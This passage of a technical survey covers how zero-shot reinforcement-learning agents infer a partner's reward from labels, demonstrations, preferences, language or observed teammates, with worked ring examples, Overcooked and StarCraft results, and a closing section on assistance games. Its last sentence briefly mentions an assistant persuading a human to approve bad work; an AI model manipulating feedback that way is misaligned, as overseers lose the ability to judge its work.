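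In a test on a 5 × 5 grid, two simulated people wanted the robot to go to the same corner, but one believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The method recovered the shared reward from either person's choices, with an error of 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) after about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips. Comparing clips with the same last state reduced the number needed, because V then cancels out. But both simulated people chose according to the formula that the method assumes, so the test doesn't show how well the formula describes real people.

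This answers part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It separates goals from false beliefs, but it assumes that the person's goals form a reward function and that they usually choose the clip they prefer. Someone who usually chose the clip they liked less would produce data that −r and −V fit perfectly. It is a reasonable normative assumption that people don't behave this way, but it doesn't rule out every systematic mistake. If someone tends to choose clips in which the robot moves smoothly, the method adds smooth movement to r, whether they value it or were merely distracted by it.

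## How the agent finds out which reward it has been given

Even if a partner's aims form a reward function, the agent still needs a task vector z for it. The standard procedure is to fit z by least squares to a sample of states labelled with rewards or, in forward-backward agents, to average r(s)B(s) over the sample. For most benchmark results, a program labels thousands of states per task. At five seconds per state, a person would need about 14 hours to label 10,000 states and about 69 hours to label the 50,000 used in some humanoid tests.

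*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) points out that the log may also be proprietary or unavailable at deployment, and that judging success from a single image isn't straightforward. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) adds that some rewards, such as a user's direct feedback or electricity prices, can't be labeled in advance.

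### Why correct labels can still give a poor policy

Suppose place 2 on the ring has a reward of 1, places 5, 6 and 7 have 0.5 each, and the rest have 0. The agent has the two features cos(πs/4) and sin(πs/4), and all eight labels are correct. Least squares gives z = (0, −0.05):

| Place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
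| Fitted reward | 0 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The three moderately good places outweigh the best one, which gets the lowest fitted reward. From place 1, the agent walks to place 6 and earns 0.5, but it would have earned 2 by stepping to place 2 and staying there.

This can't happen if the reward lies in the span of the features. Otherwise, least squares can only approximate the reward, and it weights each state by its share of the sample. If a robot holds the cup in 1% of the labelled states, the other 99% mostly determine the fit.

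*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* gives a bound on the value lost in this way. Let r̂ be the fitted reward and Δr = r̂ − r its error. Let ΔM be the successor measure of the best policy for r̂ minus that of the best policy for r. Then

loss ≤ ‖ΔM‖ · max|Δr|

where ‖ΔM‖ adds up the absolute differences in discounted visits, from the starting state where this total is largest. The proof is short:

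1. The loss is the difference between the two policies' values under r, which is −ΔM r.
2. Since r = r̂ − Δr, the loss equals ΔM Δr − ΔM r̂.
3. ΔM r̂ can't be negative, because it compares the best policy for r̂ with another policy on r̂. The loss is therefore at most ΔM Δr.
4. This sum is at most the total size of the entries of ΔM times the largest entry of Δr.

Two policies' visits can differ by at most 2/(1 − γ) in total, so this bound is never looser than the earlier one with C₂ = 2/(1 − γ). For a single goal at place 2, the earlier bound allowed a loss of 3, while the new one gives 0 because the fitted and true rewards have the same best policy. Least squares does not directly reduce ‖ΔM‖, and for Δr it minimises the average squared error rather than the largest error.

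### Separating the best states from the rest

An agent can't compute ΔM without already knowing the best policy. The paper therefore proposes a method called BLS, for "beyond least squares", that relies on two regularities: good policies spend more time in high-reward states, and rewards that rank states similarly tend to produce similar behaviour. The paper presents these as empirical observations without a guarantee. The method has three steps:

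1. Divide the labelled states into a high-reward set G and the remaining states N. For goal tasks, G contains the states with the maximum reward. For dense rewards, it contains the top 5%.
2. Fit z by least squares.
3. Improve z with 500 steps of gradient descent on the loss below, rescaling z to length 1 after each step.

log Σ exp(−φ(s)·z) over G + log Σ exp(φ(s)·z) over N + λ E[(φ(s)·z − φ(s)·z_LS)²]

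The first term raises the lowest fitted rewards in G, and the second lowers the highest in N. The third is a *trust region*, which keeps the fitted rewards close to those from the least-squares vector z_LS. The optimisation takes at most 1.4 seconds.

In the ring example, G contains only place 2. The first two terms are smallest when z points at place 2, which is where the agent should go from place 1. But these terms depend only on whether each state is in G or N. If place 1 has a reward of −3 and place 2 has a reward of 1, they treat place 1 like other ordinary places. An agent that relied on them alone would walk from place 0 through place 1 and earn −2, while the least-squares agent avoids the penalty and earns 0. The trust region keeps some information about the penalty, and λ determines how much.

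The table shows the average success rates, in per cent, of BLS on nine goal tasks, five in mazes and four with objects, using five ways of learning features.

| Features | Least squares, sensors | BLS, sensors | Least squares, images | BLS, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| ICVF | 25.8 | 28.3 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
| Hilbert | 31.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| Forward-backward | 40.8 | 44.8 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
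| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 39.8 |

The number of features also matters less with BLS. In one maze, the success rate with least squares fell from 74% with 50 features to 9% with 500. With BLS, it stayed between about 80% and 88% for every number of features tested, from 25 to 1,000.

On dense rewards, BLS improved performance on 18 of 20 control tasks, averaged over four kinds of features, and on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks. With forward-backward features alone, performance improved on ten control tasks and got worse on the other ten. The mean return across all 20 rose from 553 to 599, but gains on four tasks account for the whole increase.

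Least squares is also a weak baseline for the humanoid. Over five separately trained agents, BLS raised the return from least squares' 0.50 of an expert's to 0.65. Tirinzoni and colleagues had already used a weighted average that multiplies each state's contribution by e^(10r). It scored 0.61, as did averaging B over the high-reward states. BLS still improved on the weighted average, reaching 0.70 when it started from that instead of the least-squares vector.

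λ needs to be small for sparse rewards and large for dense ones. BLS also needs as many labels as least squares, 10,000 for most tasks and 50,000 for the humanoid. It makes better use of them, but a partner still can't provide that many.

### Searching for a better task vector

Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, judge a task vector by the behaviour it produces. They estimate how much more often the policy π_z visits a state and action than the log does:

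w(s, a) = (1 − γ) F̄(z) · B(s, a)

Here F̄(z) is the average of F over the starting states and the actions that π_z takes there. Averaging w times the reward over the log estimates the policy's return. The agent can therefore improve z by gradient ascent on this estimate, without running the policy. Penalties discourage extreme weights and large departures from the initial z.

Without these safeguards, the estimate is proportional to F̄(z) · z_r, apart from a constant. Touati and Ollivier suggested this quantity as a fallback for comparing learned policies on a new reward. The search can help when another learned policy does better on the reward than the one labelled z_r, but it can't recover a part of the reward that B doesn't represent.

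Asadulaev and colleagues report consistent gains on control, humanoid and maze benchmarks. When the BLS researchers tested the method with forward-backward agents on their nine goal tasks, it averaged a 40.2% success rate, compared with 40.8% for least squares. The effect varied widely between tasks. Success rose from 7.6% to 33.5% on one manipulation task and fell from 69.9% to 51.9% in one maze.

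*Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) lets the agent practise once the reward is known. One of its methods, ReLA, starts from the zero-shot task vector and divides the Q-value into two parts:

Q = F · z_r + Q_residual

The residual is the value of the part of the reward that the features couldn't express. A small new network learns it from the rewards the agent receives while acting, and the agent adjusts z to increase the total value. The other method, LoLA, needs no new network. It draws task vectors from a normal distribution around z_r, measures the rewards each earns over a fixed number of steps, and estimates the later rewards with F · z_r. It then moves the distribution towards the vectors that do well.

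ReLA can account for rewards outside the span when it evaluates a policy, but it can only choose among behaviours the agent already has. ReLA and LoLA both train on the task after the reward arrives, so they aren't zero-shot by Touati and colleagues' definition. They also did poorly in the BLS paper's comparison, which gave each method 20 episodes of practice per task. Averaged over the five kinds of features, the success rate was 20.8% for ReLA, 27.7% for LoLA, 28.7% for least squares and 35.1% for BLS. These tasks are hard for methods that learn by practice, because an agent that doesn't reach the goal learns little about where the goal is.

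### Rewards received while acting

A partner could instead score the agent's behaviour as it happens. Rupf and colleagues treat this as a *linear bandit*. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an option and sees only that option's payoff. In the linear version, each payoff is a weighted sum of the option's known features, and the agent has to learn the weights. Here the options are task vectors z, their features are the successor features ψ(s, z), and the weights are the partner's task vector.

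Their method, OpTI-BFM, updates a least-squares estimate after every reward:

ẑ = V⁻¹ Σ φ(sᵢ) rᵢ, with V = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ) φ(sᵢ)ᵀ

V records how thoroughly the agent has explored each direction in the feature space. At every step, the agent follows the task vector with the highest optimistic value,

ψ(s, z) · ẑ + β √(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z))

where the second term is large for policies that lead to unfamiliar features.

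Suppose the agent on the ring has one feature per place, with λ = β = 1. It has stayed at place 0 for three steps and received a reward of 0.4 each time, so it estimates the reward there as 1.2/4 = 0.3. Staying there has an optimistic value of 2 · 0.3 + 2/√4 = 1.6. Moving to place 1, which it has never visited, and staying there has an optimistic value of 0 + 2/√1 = 2. The agent therefore moves, and if the reward at place 1 is −3, it learns this only when it gets there.

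Rupf and colleagues tested the method with a forward-backward agent on 12 movement tasks. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it performed as well as the same agent given 50,000 labelled states. They also proved that, for a version that changes z only between episodes, the total expected shortfall over n episodes grows roughly as d√n, where d is the number of features, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes exact successor features and a reward within their span, apart from random noise. The method did well in the experiments even though these assumptions don't hold exactly there.

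The agent receives a reward at every step, so a person would have to give 5,000 scores in real time over five episodes. In the tests, the simulator supplied them. Rupf and colleagues note that the agent could learn more efficiently if it could choose when to request a score. In the grid of 81 coloured cells used by Grigsby and colleagues, online inference eventually matched the standard procedure, but its performance had barely levelled off after six episodes.

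OpTI-BFM can also track a reward that changes over time. In one test, the target speed of a simulated walker changed after 10,000 steps. An agent that weighted all its observations equally was slow to adapt, while one that gave less weight to older observations followed the target more closely. Discounting older observations too strongly kept the agent uncertain about the reward and could make it perform poorly.

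Bagot and colleagues propose nearly the same rule and test it in a 9 × 9 grid as a proof of concept. They argue that the pretrained agent should do the exploring itself because, if its features describe position but not speed, it has no reason to try different speeds. Neither method updates the agent's networks, so both count as zero-shot under Zheng and colleagues' definition. But neither produces a good policy immediately, as Touati and colleagues require, because the agent has to act first to find out what the task is.

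### Demonstrations

A partner may find it easier to show a behaviour than to score it. One way to turn a demonstration into a reward is to divide how often the demonstration visits a state by how often the log does:

r(s) = ρ_demo(s) / ρ_log(s)

Averaging r(s)B(s) over the log then gives the average of B over the demonstrated states, so the agent can compute z from these states without labels or training. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) use this rule in *RLZero* and note its similarity to earlier work by Pirotta and colleagues on imitation with behavioural foundation models.

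The rule copies what a demonstration includes better than what it avoids. Suppose a partner wants to be at place 2, with a reward of 1, and dislikes place 1, with a reward of −3. They demonstrate the long way round, visiting places 0, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 once each and then staying at place 2 for six steps. If the log visits all places equally, the ratio is 4 at place 2, 0.67 at the six other visited places, and 0 at place 1. With these ratios as the reward, the route from place 0 through place 1 earns 4 and the demonstrated route earns 1.54, so the agent goes through the place the partner was trying to avoid.

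The logarithm of the ratio would fix this example, because it gives place 1 a reward of minus infinity. Sikchi and colleagues derive this version from a bound on the difference between the agent's visits and the demonstrator's. But it requires training a discriminator for each task, and it penalises places that the demonstrator had no reason to visit. They found that both versions performed almost identically and chose the simpler one. Their tasks were mostly poses and movements, which don't test whether the agent learns what to avoid.

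Sikchi and colleagues applied the simpler rule to 17 video clips, some from YouTube and others generated by AI. Since the people and animals in the clips have different bodies from the agent, the method matches each frame to the most similar image in the agent's own log and uses the corresponding state. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, then compared the results with those of SMODICE, which trains a new policy for each clip. GPT-4o chose the zero-shot agent in 80% of comparisons for a two-dimensional figure and in all comparisons for a three-dimensional humanoid.

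The partner provides only one clip, and the method is still strictly zero-shot. Real people appear in some of the clips, but they weren't trying to teach the agent anything, and people didn't judge the results. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can copy a visible movement, which is easier than working out why someone made it.

### Comparisons between behaviours

People can often say which of two clips they prefer even when they can't give either a score. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of such choices, assumes that a clip's chance of being preferred grows with its total reward. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, apply it to a forward-backward agent. If the reward is a weighted sum of B's outputs and B is normalised, a clip's average reward is z · B(σ), where B(σ) is the average of B over the clip σ. The agent then finds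 z by minimising

−log [ exp(z · B(σ⁺)) / (exp(z · B(σ⁺)) + exp(z · B(σ⁻))) ]

averaged over all pairs, where σ⁺ is the preferred clip and σ⁻ the other. This function is convex in z, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. The agent also doesn't need to train a separate network to predict rewards.

A single comparison gives little information about individual states. Suppose the partner who dislikes place 1 compares walking from place 0 through 1 to 2 with walking from place 0 through 7 to 6. The first clip has a total reward of −2 and the second has 0, so they prefer the second. This comparison lowers the fitted rewards of places 1 and 2 equally, even though the partner likes place 2. Separating them requires another comparison, such as staying at place 2 against staying at place 6. The formula also ignores what the partner expects to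 happen after a clip ends, which can cause the kind of mistaken inference that Marklund and Van Roy describe.

Yang and colleagues tested the method with 2,000 comparisons per task. A program generated the preferences from the true returns, counting clips with similar returns as ties in most tasks. The table shows mean returns over four tasks for each body. "Best rival" is the highest average among five existing methods for learning from preferences.

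| Body | Best rival | Fitting z only | Also fine-tuning the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point in a maze | 338 | 69 | 571 |

Fitting z alone works well on the three bodies but fails in the maze. (The paper gives the cheetah's average score with this method as 345, but the cheetah's four task scores average 424.) Fine-tuning helps everywhere, but it changes F, B and the policy for one partner's task, so the fine-tuned version is no longer zero-shot.

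At ten seconds per pair, 2,000 comparisons would take a person about five and a half hours. On the quadruped, cutting the number to 200, which would take about half an hour, lowered the fine-tuned agent's performance by only around 10%. The agent also still outperformed the rival methods when 20% of the preferences were reversed at random. Real people's errors are harder to handle than random reversals because they may all be biased in the same direction.

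Yang and colleagues also used existing datasets with preferences from real people. In two tests with a robot hand that manipulates a pen, the fine-tuned agent scored 70 and 89, compared with 76 and 75 for the best competing method. In a button-pressing task, it succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 70% for the best competing method. These are the only results based on feedback from real people among the methods discussed here, and they don't show whether fitting z alone would have been enough.

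### Language

Sikchi and colleagues built RLZero to accept a written instruction. It has three stages:

1. *Imagine*: a video model generates a short clip of the agent's body doing what the instruction describes. The model learns from images in the log without captions, and a pretrained video-language encoder connects its clips to the words.
2. *Project*: for each generated frame, the method finds the most similar real frame in the log, also comparing a few preceding frames so that it can take movement into account.
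3. *Imitate*: the agent averages B over the corresponding states and follows the policy for that task vector.

The method trains no network after the instruction arrives, and the whole process takes about 25 seconds. GenRL, the closest competing method, trains a new policy for each instruction, which takes three to five hours on a GPU.

Sikchi and colleagues wrote 25 instructions for four simulated bodies, including "do lunges", "walk using three legs" and "lie still", and ran each with five random seeds. GPT-4o compared each result with that of a baseline policy trained on rewards from an image-language model. It preferred RLZero to the baseline in 83.2% of cases and GenRL to the baseline in 76.8%, a difference of 8 out of 125 comparisons. Sikchi and colleagues cite research in which models used as judges agreed with people up to 79.3% of the time, so the difference could easily come from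 errors by the judge. RLZero's much shorter computation time is the clearer advantage.

RLZero averaged 295 and GenRL 246 on a measure of how closely the behaviour matched the projected frames. This measure tests the third stage, but an agent that faithfully imitated the wrong video would also score highly. In the earlier stages, the video model couldn't properly generate a walker kicking or a figure raising its hand while standing still, and it was sensitive to the wording of instructions. Image matching sometimes picked frames because of their background, or confused the walker's head with its legs.

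A partner can at least watch the generated clip and see some of these mistakes before the agent moves. Using a small network to convert instructions directly into task vectors, without a clip, removes this check. It also lowered the win rate on the walker from 91.4% to 65.7%.

RLZero needs only a one-sentence instruction and is strictly zero-shot. However, researchers wrote the instructions and a language model judged the results, so the experiment didn't include anyone who wanted something from the agent. Like a demonstration, a generated clip can show a robot taking a detour, but the averaging rule may not preserve the reason for it.

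### Acting on a mistaken reward

However the partner communicates the reward, the agent receives a task vector z and follows the policy trained for it. If z is wrong, the agent pursues the wrong reward just as skilfully. Better pretraining doesn't help, because it makes the agent better at maximising whatever reward z represents.

Yang and colleagues show this effect on two walker tasks. They trained a separate network to predict rewards from comparisons and used its predictions to compute z for a forward-backward agent. The predicted rewards clustered in the middle of the range and did not separate good states from bad ones. The agent earned substantially lower returns than it did with the true rewards, although it had the same set of policies available in both cases.

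The agent also doesn't act more cautiously when evidence about the reward is weak, because the length of z doesn't affect the policy. When the ring has rewards of 1 and 0.9 at opposite places, z is only (0.025, 0), but the agent heads for place 0 just as it would with z = (25, 0).

OpTI-BFM tracks its uncertainty, but uses it to explore. It acts on the most favourable reward that fits its observations. Subtracting the uncertainty term instead of adding it would make the agent cautious. In the earlier example, staying at place 0 would then have a value of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and moving to place 1 would have a value of 0 − 2 = −2. The agent would stay at place 0 and never find out whether place 1 is better, unless it could ask its partner.

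## Acting with partners who have rewards of their own

A partner who acts beside the agent changes M, so even an agent with exactly the right task vector can fail. If the partner takes action b in state s with probability π_H(b | s), the agent experiences these transition probabilities:

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) · π_H(b | s)

Unlike P, which describes the effect of both players' actions together, P′ depends on the partner. The log contains only samples from P′, so the agent's successor measures are correct only for partners who behave like those in the log.

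Adding the partner's position to the state doesn't solve this. Suppose the agent is at place 0 on the ring, the reward is 1 at place 2, and the discount is 0.9, so short delays reduce the return only a little. A partner stands at place 1. Half of the logged attempts to go right involve partners who step aside at once, and the other half involve partners who never move. The agent learns that going right works half the time and treats each attempt as independent of the last. It values going right at 8.2 and going the long way round at 5.9, so it goes right. If the partner is one who never moves, the agent keeps trying forever and gets no reward.

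This policy earns 4.5 on average over both kinds of partner, less than the 5.9 from always going left. Trying once and turning back after a failure would earn 7.2, but the agent would have to remember the first attempt, which the state doesn't include.

A partner may also adapt to the agent. Someone who notices that a robot always gives way may stop giving way themselves. P′ then depends on the agent's policy. A forward-backward agent uses a single log to predict where thousands of policies lead, assuming that the same transitions apply to all of them. That assumption fails when the partner adapts, even if the partner is the same person recorded in the log.

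### A pool of partners with different tastes

One remedy is to train the agent with many kinds of partner. Yu and colleagues did this with *Hidden-Utility Self-Play* (HSP), the method behind their lemma on hidden rewards. They tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks fill a pot with three ingredients, wait for the soup and deliver it on a dish, which earns both the same reward. In a layout called Distant Tomato, onion soup and tomato soup are each worth 20, and a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes is worth nothing. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that a team scores most by making only onion soup.

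An earlier method, fictitious co-play (FCP), trains the agent with a pool of independently trained partners and their less skilled earlier versions. In Distant Tomato, the policies in the FCP pool varied in skill, but all of them learned to cook only onions. The resulting agent therefore ruined the soup by adding onions when its partner fetched only tomatoes.

HSP builds a pool with different preferences:

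1. Write a partner's hidden reward as a weighted sum of game events, φ · w, and draw the weights at random from short lists. In Distant Tomato, putting an onion in a pot gets −10, 0 or 10, and taking a tomato from the dispenser gets 0, 10 or 20. The game's own reward gets a weight of 0 or 1.
2. For each of 36 draws, train two policies together. One maximises the hidden reward and the other maximises the game's reward.
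3. Keep 18 of the 36 biased partners, choosing ones that differ in how often they cause each event.
4. Add 18 policies trained on the game's reward alone, which are three training stages of six policies.
5. Train the final agent on the game's reward, with partners drawn at random from this pool of 36. Its network has a memory, so it can adapt to what the partner has done so far.

The partner's hidden reward, φ · w, has the same form as a reward in successor features, but the agent never receives w or tries to maximise φ · w. It maximises the game's reward while playing with a partner who acts on φ · w. HSP therefore prepares the agent for changes in M while r stays the same. The agent helps with tomato soup only because a ruined soup loses points.

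A larger pool can lead to worse scores. When Yu and colleagues skipped the selection in step 3, the pool grew to 54 policies, but the score with simulated human partners in a layout called Counter Circuit fell from 107 to 84. They attribute the drop to near-duplicates among the biased policies.

### Results with simulated and real partners

Yu and colleagues compared HSP with FCP and two other methods that train on pools of partners, each with a pool of 36. With partners that imitate recorded human play, HSP scored slightly higher than the others in one layout and about the same as the best of them in two. These imitations covered only a narrow part of what people do in the game, so Yu and colleagues also scripted partners with strong habits and checked that none matched a policy in HSP's pool.

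| Layout | Habit of the scripted partner | HSP | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Puts onions in pots | 377 | 335 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves onions on counters | 121 | 124 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves dishes on counters | 79 | 57 |
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots | 278 | 23 |
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots and delivers soup | 235 | 180 |
| Many Orders | Puts tomatoes in pots | 318 | 283 |

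The largest gain comes from the habit that motivated the method. The list of possible preferences included tomato events, so the agent had practised with similar partners. A partner whose preferences involve something outside the list, such as keeping one corner of the kitchen clear, would be a harder test. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the events takes knowledge of the game.

The researchers then recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five layouts, and slowed the agents down to human speed. Over 90% of the volunteers had never played Overcooked. They first played freely and ranked the agents by how much they helped. HSP ranked first in every layout except Coordination Ring, where people preferred another agent. In that ring-shaped kitchen, the volunteers' main complaint was that the players blocked each other, and HSP was the only agent that made way.

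In the second stage, the volunteers tried to score as many points as possible. These are the average scores over both starting positions:

| Layout | HSP | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 327 | 330 |
| Coordination Ring | 187 | 188 |
| Counter Circuit | 157 | 136 |
| Distant Tomato | 319 | 336 |
| Many Orders | 383 | 324 |

In Distant Tomato, HSP had the lowest average score of the four methods, although scores varied so much between games that the differences mean little. HSP did handle tomatoes better, correctly adding one to a partly filled tomato pot 1.4 times on average, while the other agents never did. But the researchers had told the volunteers to aim for points, which in this layout means cooking onions. Scores therefore can't measure how well an agent serves someone who wants tomato soup regardless of points. The rankings from free play are better evidence of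 that, though they come from only 12 people per layout.

### Varying the partner without a list of events

*State-Blocked Coordination*, which Kang and colleagues published in 2026, doesn't need a designer to list events. It trains partners to avoid particular states, drawn from the agent's own experience:

reward = game reward − α Σ 1 / (distance to a blocked state + ε)

where the sum runs over the blocked states and ε is a small constant. A partner who has to avoid one part of the kitchen finds another route to the same goal. Blocking an essential state, such as the place where players pick up dishes, would produce a useless partner. The method therefore estimates how much each blocked state lowers the partner's score, and gradually stops choosing the most damaging ones. The final agent trains on the unmodified reward, partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners.

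Kang and colleagues tested agents with partners from separate training runs of the same method. In Counter Circuit, their agents scored 168 and the best competing method scored 107. In Coordination Ring, the scores were 316 and 175. Without the blocked partners, their score in Counter Circuit fell to 38. In a study with 40 people, their agent scored highest in all five layouts and had the fewest collisions with people per delivery, and participants rated it the smoothest to work with.

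HSP was not among the six rival methods, so the results don't show which of the two works better. The results also cover a narrower kind of difference between partners. The trained partners differ in how they move around the kitchen, which changes M, but the layouts contain only onions and all players want to deliver the same soup.

### Inferring teammates' rewards by watching

*Ad hoc teamwork* research studies agents that join unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination. According to *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), the standard problem gives the agent the task's reward and assumes that its teammates are cooperative and outside its control. In *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022), the agent sees no rewards and instead infers which task from a fixed pool its teammates are doing. In Overcooked and two pursuit games, it finished almost as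 quickly as if it had known the task.

A pool of tasks is finite, while weights on several objectives can vary continuously. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, let the agent infer such weights. Before deployment, they draw random weights, train simulated teammates to maximise the resulting reward, and train the agent to help them. The agent's policy takes the weights as an input. At deployment, it watches its teammates and updates the probability of each possible reward R:

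p(R | behaviour) ∝ p(R) · Πᵢ [ Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) K_R(R, Rⱼ) / Σₗ K_R(R, Rₗ) ]

Each xᵢ is an observation and action of the teammates. Each xⱼ comes from a library of behaviour generated under a known reward Rⱼ, and K and K_R measure similarity. A reward becomes more probable if similar rewards in the library produced behaviour like the teammates'. The agent then feeds its estimate of the reward into the pretrained policy, which needs no further training.

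This is a reward-conditioned policy also trained with partners, so it covers both r and M. Behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes, so the method relies on teammates acting much like the ones in its library. It would infer the wrong goals for a teammate who shared those partners' goals but pursued them in an unusual way.

Zhang and colleagues tested the agent in combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft, with rewards that ranged from protecting friendly units to damaging enemy ones. On one map, they paired it with 11 kinds of teammate. Its average reward was 2.31, compared with 2.07 for the best agent with a fixed style and 1.80 for the best agent trained on many rewards without inferring the current one. It came within 4% of the best agent for every kind of teammate. In a simpler chasing game, the teammates changed their goals every 20 rounds, and the agent adapted within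 5 to 10 rounds. All the teammates were software, and their rewards combined objectives also used in training.

### Letting people set the weights

A partner who is present could also tell the agent what to do. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) used a method they call *Behavior Shaping* to train an Overcooked agent whose policy takes three reward weights as input. The weights set rewards for putting onions in pots, putting soup on dishes and delivering it, which are added to the shared reward of 1 per delivery. They drew the weights from a normal distribution for each episode, so the agent learns many styles of play and practises with partners who have many styles.

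The first of two studies hid the weights from 59 participants and set them all to 0. It compared the Behavior Shaping agent with one trained only on the standard reward. Teams with the Behavior Shaping agent scored higher in four of five layouts, and participants preferred it in the same four. In the fifth, Forced Coordination, one cook passes ingredients and dishes to another, who does all the cooking and delivering. The weights affect only the second cook. Changing them added little useful variety and sometimes left the first cook with a partner who avoided cooking. Random rewards therefore prepare an agent for partners only if they vary the behaviour that matters in that kitchen.

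In the second study, 116 people played with the same kind of agent under three conditions: they could set the weights, see weights they couldn't change, or play without seeing any. The two controls, one for onions and one for plating and delivery, each had the settings "Discourage", "Neutral" and "Encourage". After accounting for the score, participants rated the agent they could control as more effective and more enjoyable than the other two. They also chose it most often for a final round. Seeing the weights made the agent seem more predictable, but being able to change them didn't add to this.

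People did not always choose the settings that scored best, even though they earned a bonus for each delivery. In three layouts, they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other when different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as some evidence that people value predictability over points. Alternatively, the participants may not have known which settings were best, since they had only three rounds in each layout to try them.

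Letting people set the weights avoids inference, because the partner supplies the three-number task vector directly. But those numbers describe how the agent should behave, which may differ from what the partner wants to achieve. A person who enjoys cooking might discourage the agent from touching the onions and still want as much soup as possible. They have to decide how to divide the work and translate that into weights. This is easy with three weights, but nobody could do it by hand with the 50 or more numbers in a typical forward-backward task vector.

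### Acting on the average reward

If nobody has told the agent what they want, it may be left with several possible rewards. Suppose it believes that the reward is Rᵢ with probability pᵢ and will learn nothing more. Ollivier's argument about rewards that share a task vector then applies, because a policy's expected return equals its return on the average reward:

Σ pᵢ (M Rᵢ) = M (Σ pᵢ Rᵢ) = M R̄

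where M is the policy's successor measure and R̄ is the average reward. The best policy is therefore the one that is optimal for R̄. A forward-backward agent can find it without extra work, because the task vector for R̄ is simply Σ pᵢ zᵢ.

Acting on the most likely reward can be worse than acting on the average reward. Suppose the partner certainly wants the agent at place 2, with a reward of 1, and there is a 40% chance that they also assign −10 to place 1. With a discount of 0.9, an agent acting on the most likely reward goes from place 0 straight through place 1 and earns 9 − 4 = 5 on average. The average reward at place 1 is −4, so an agent acting on the average goes the long way round and earns 5.9. Zhang and colleagues likewise argue for using an unbiased estimate of the reward instead of the most probable one.

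This equation uses the same M for every possible reward. That is reasonable if the partner is elsewhere, but a partner in the room acts on their own reward, so M changes along with R. The expected return is then Σ pᵢ Mᵢ Rᵢ, and averaging M and R separately can give the wrong answer.

For example, suppose the partner wants the agent at place 2 with probability 0.6 and at place 6 with probability 0.4. The partner keeps place 1 clear if they want the agent at place 2, and otherwise stands there. An agent that goes right reaches place 2 exactly when the partner wants it there, and earns 0.6 · 9 = 5.4 on average. If the agent averages visits and rewards separately, it expects 5.4 discounted visits to place 2, each worth 0.6, for a total of 3.2. Going left to place 6 is worth 9 · 0.4 = 3.6, so the agent chooses left, the worse option, because the separate averages ignore the link between the partner's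 behaviour and their reward.

### What a question is worth

The other assumption was that the agent learns nothing more about the reward. Suppose instead that the agent can spend one step at place 0 asking the partner which place they want. The probabilities are the same, but both routes are now clear, and places 2 and 6 are both two steps away.

| Plan | Partner wants place 2 | Partner wants place 6 | Average |
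|---|---|---|---|
| Go to place 2 | 9 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Go to place 6 | 0 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Ask, then go | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Asking delays the agent by one step, which multiplies the return by 0.9, but the agent then always goes to the right place. An agent that optimises the average reward never asks, because it calculates the value of asking as if it would go to place 2 whatever happens. That value is 0.9 · 5.4 = 4.9, which is less than the 5.4 for going there without asking.

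Here, asking is better than guessing as long as the discount is greater than the probability that the best guess is right. At a discount of 0.9, the agent could wait up to four steps for the answer and still do better than by guessing. With the ring's usual discount of 0.5, it should go to place 2 without asking. Asking can also be better when the answer is sometimes wrong. If the answer is correct with probability q, asking at a discount of 0.9 earns 8.1q, which is more than the 5.4 from guessing when q is above two thirds.

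An ordinary zero-shot agent has no single task vector for "ask, then do what the partner says", because each vector selects a policy that depends only on the state, and the best policy here also depends on the partner's answer. A designer could add a separate program that asks the question, computes a new task vector from the answer and restarts the agent with it. That program would have to decide when a question is worth the delay, because the pretrained representation doesn't.

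### Assistance games

An *assistance game* builds this decision into the problem. Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did so in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game as follows. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function,

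R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ describes the goal. At the start, θ comes from a known probability distribution, and only the human sees it. The human's policy depends on the state and θ. The assistant's policy depends on the history of states and actions, so it can use whatever the human's actions reveal about θ. Both try to maximise the expected discounted sum of R.

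In the asking example, θ is "place 2" or "place 6", the question is one of the assistant's actions, and the answer is one of the human's actions. Under the best policy, the assistant asks, because its return includes the rewards from what it does after hearing the answer. The assistant also gains nothing by persuading the human to approve of bad work, since its return depends on the true θ instead of on the human's feedback.

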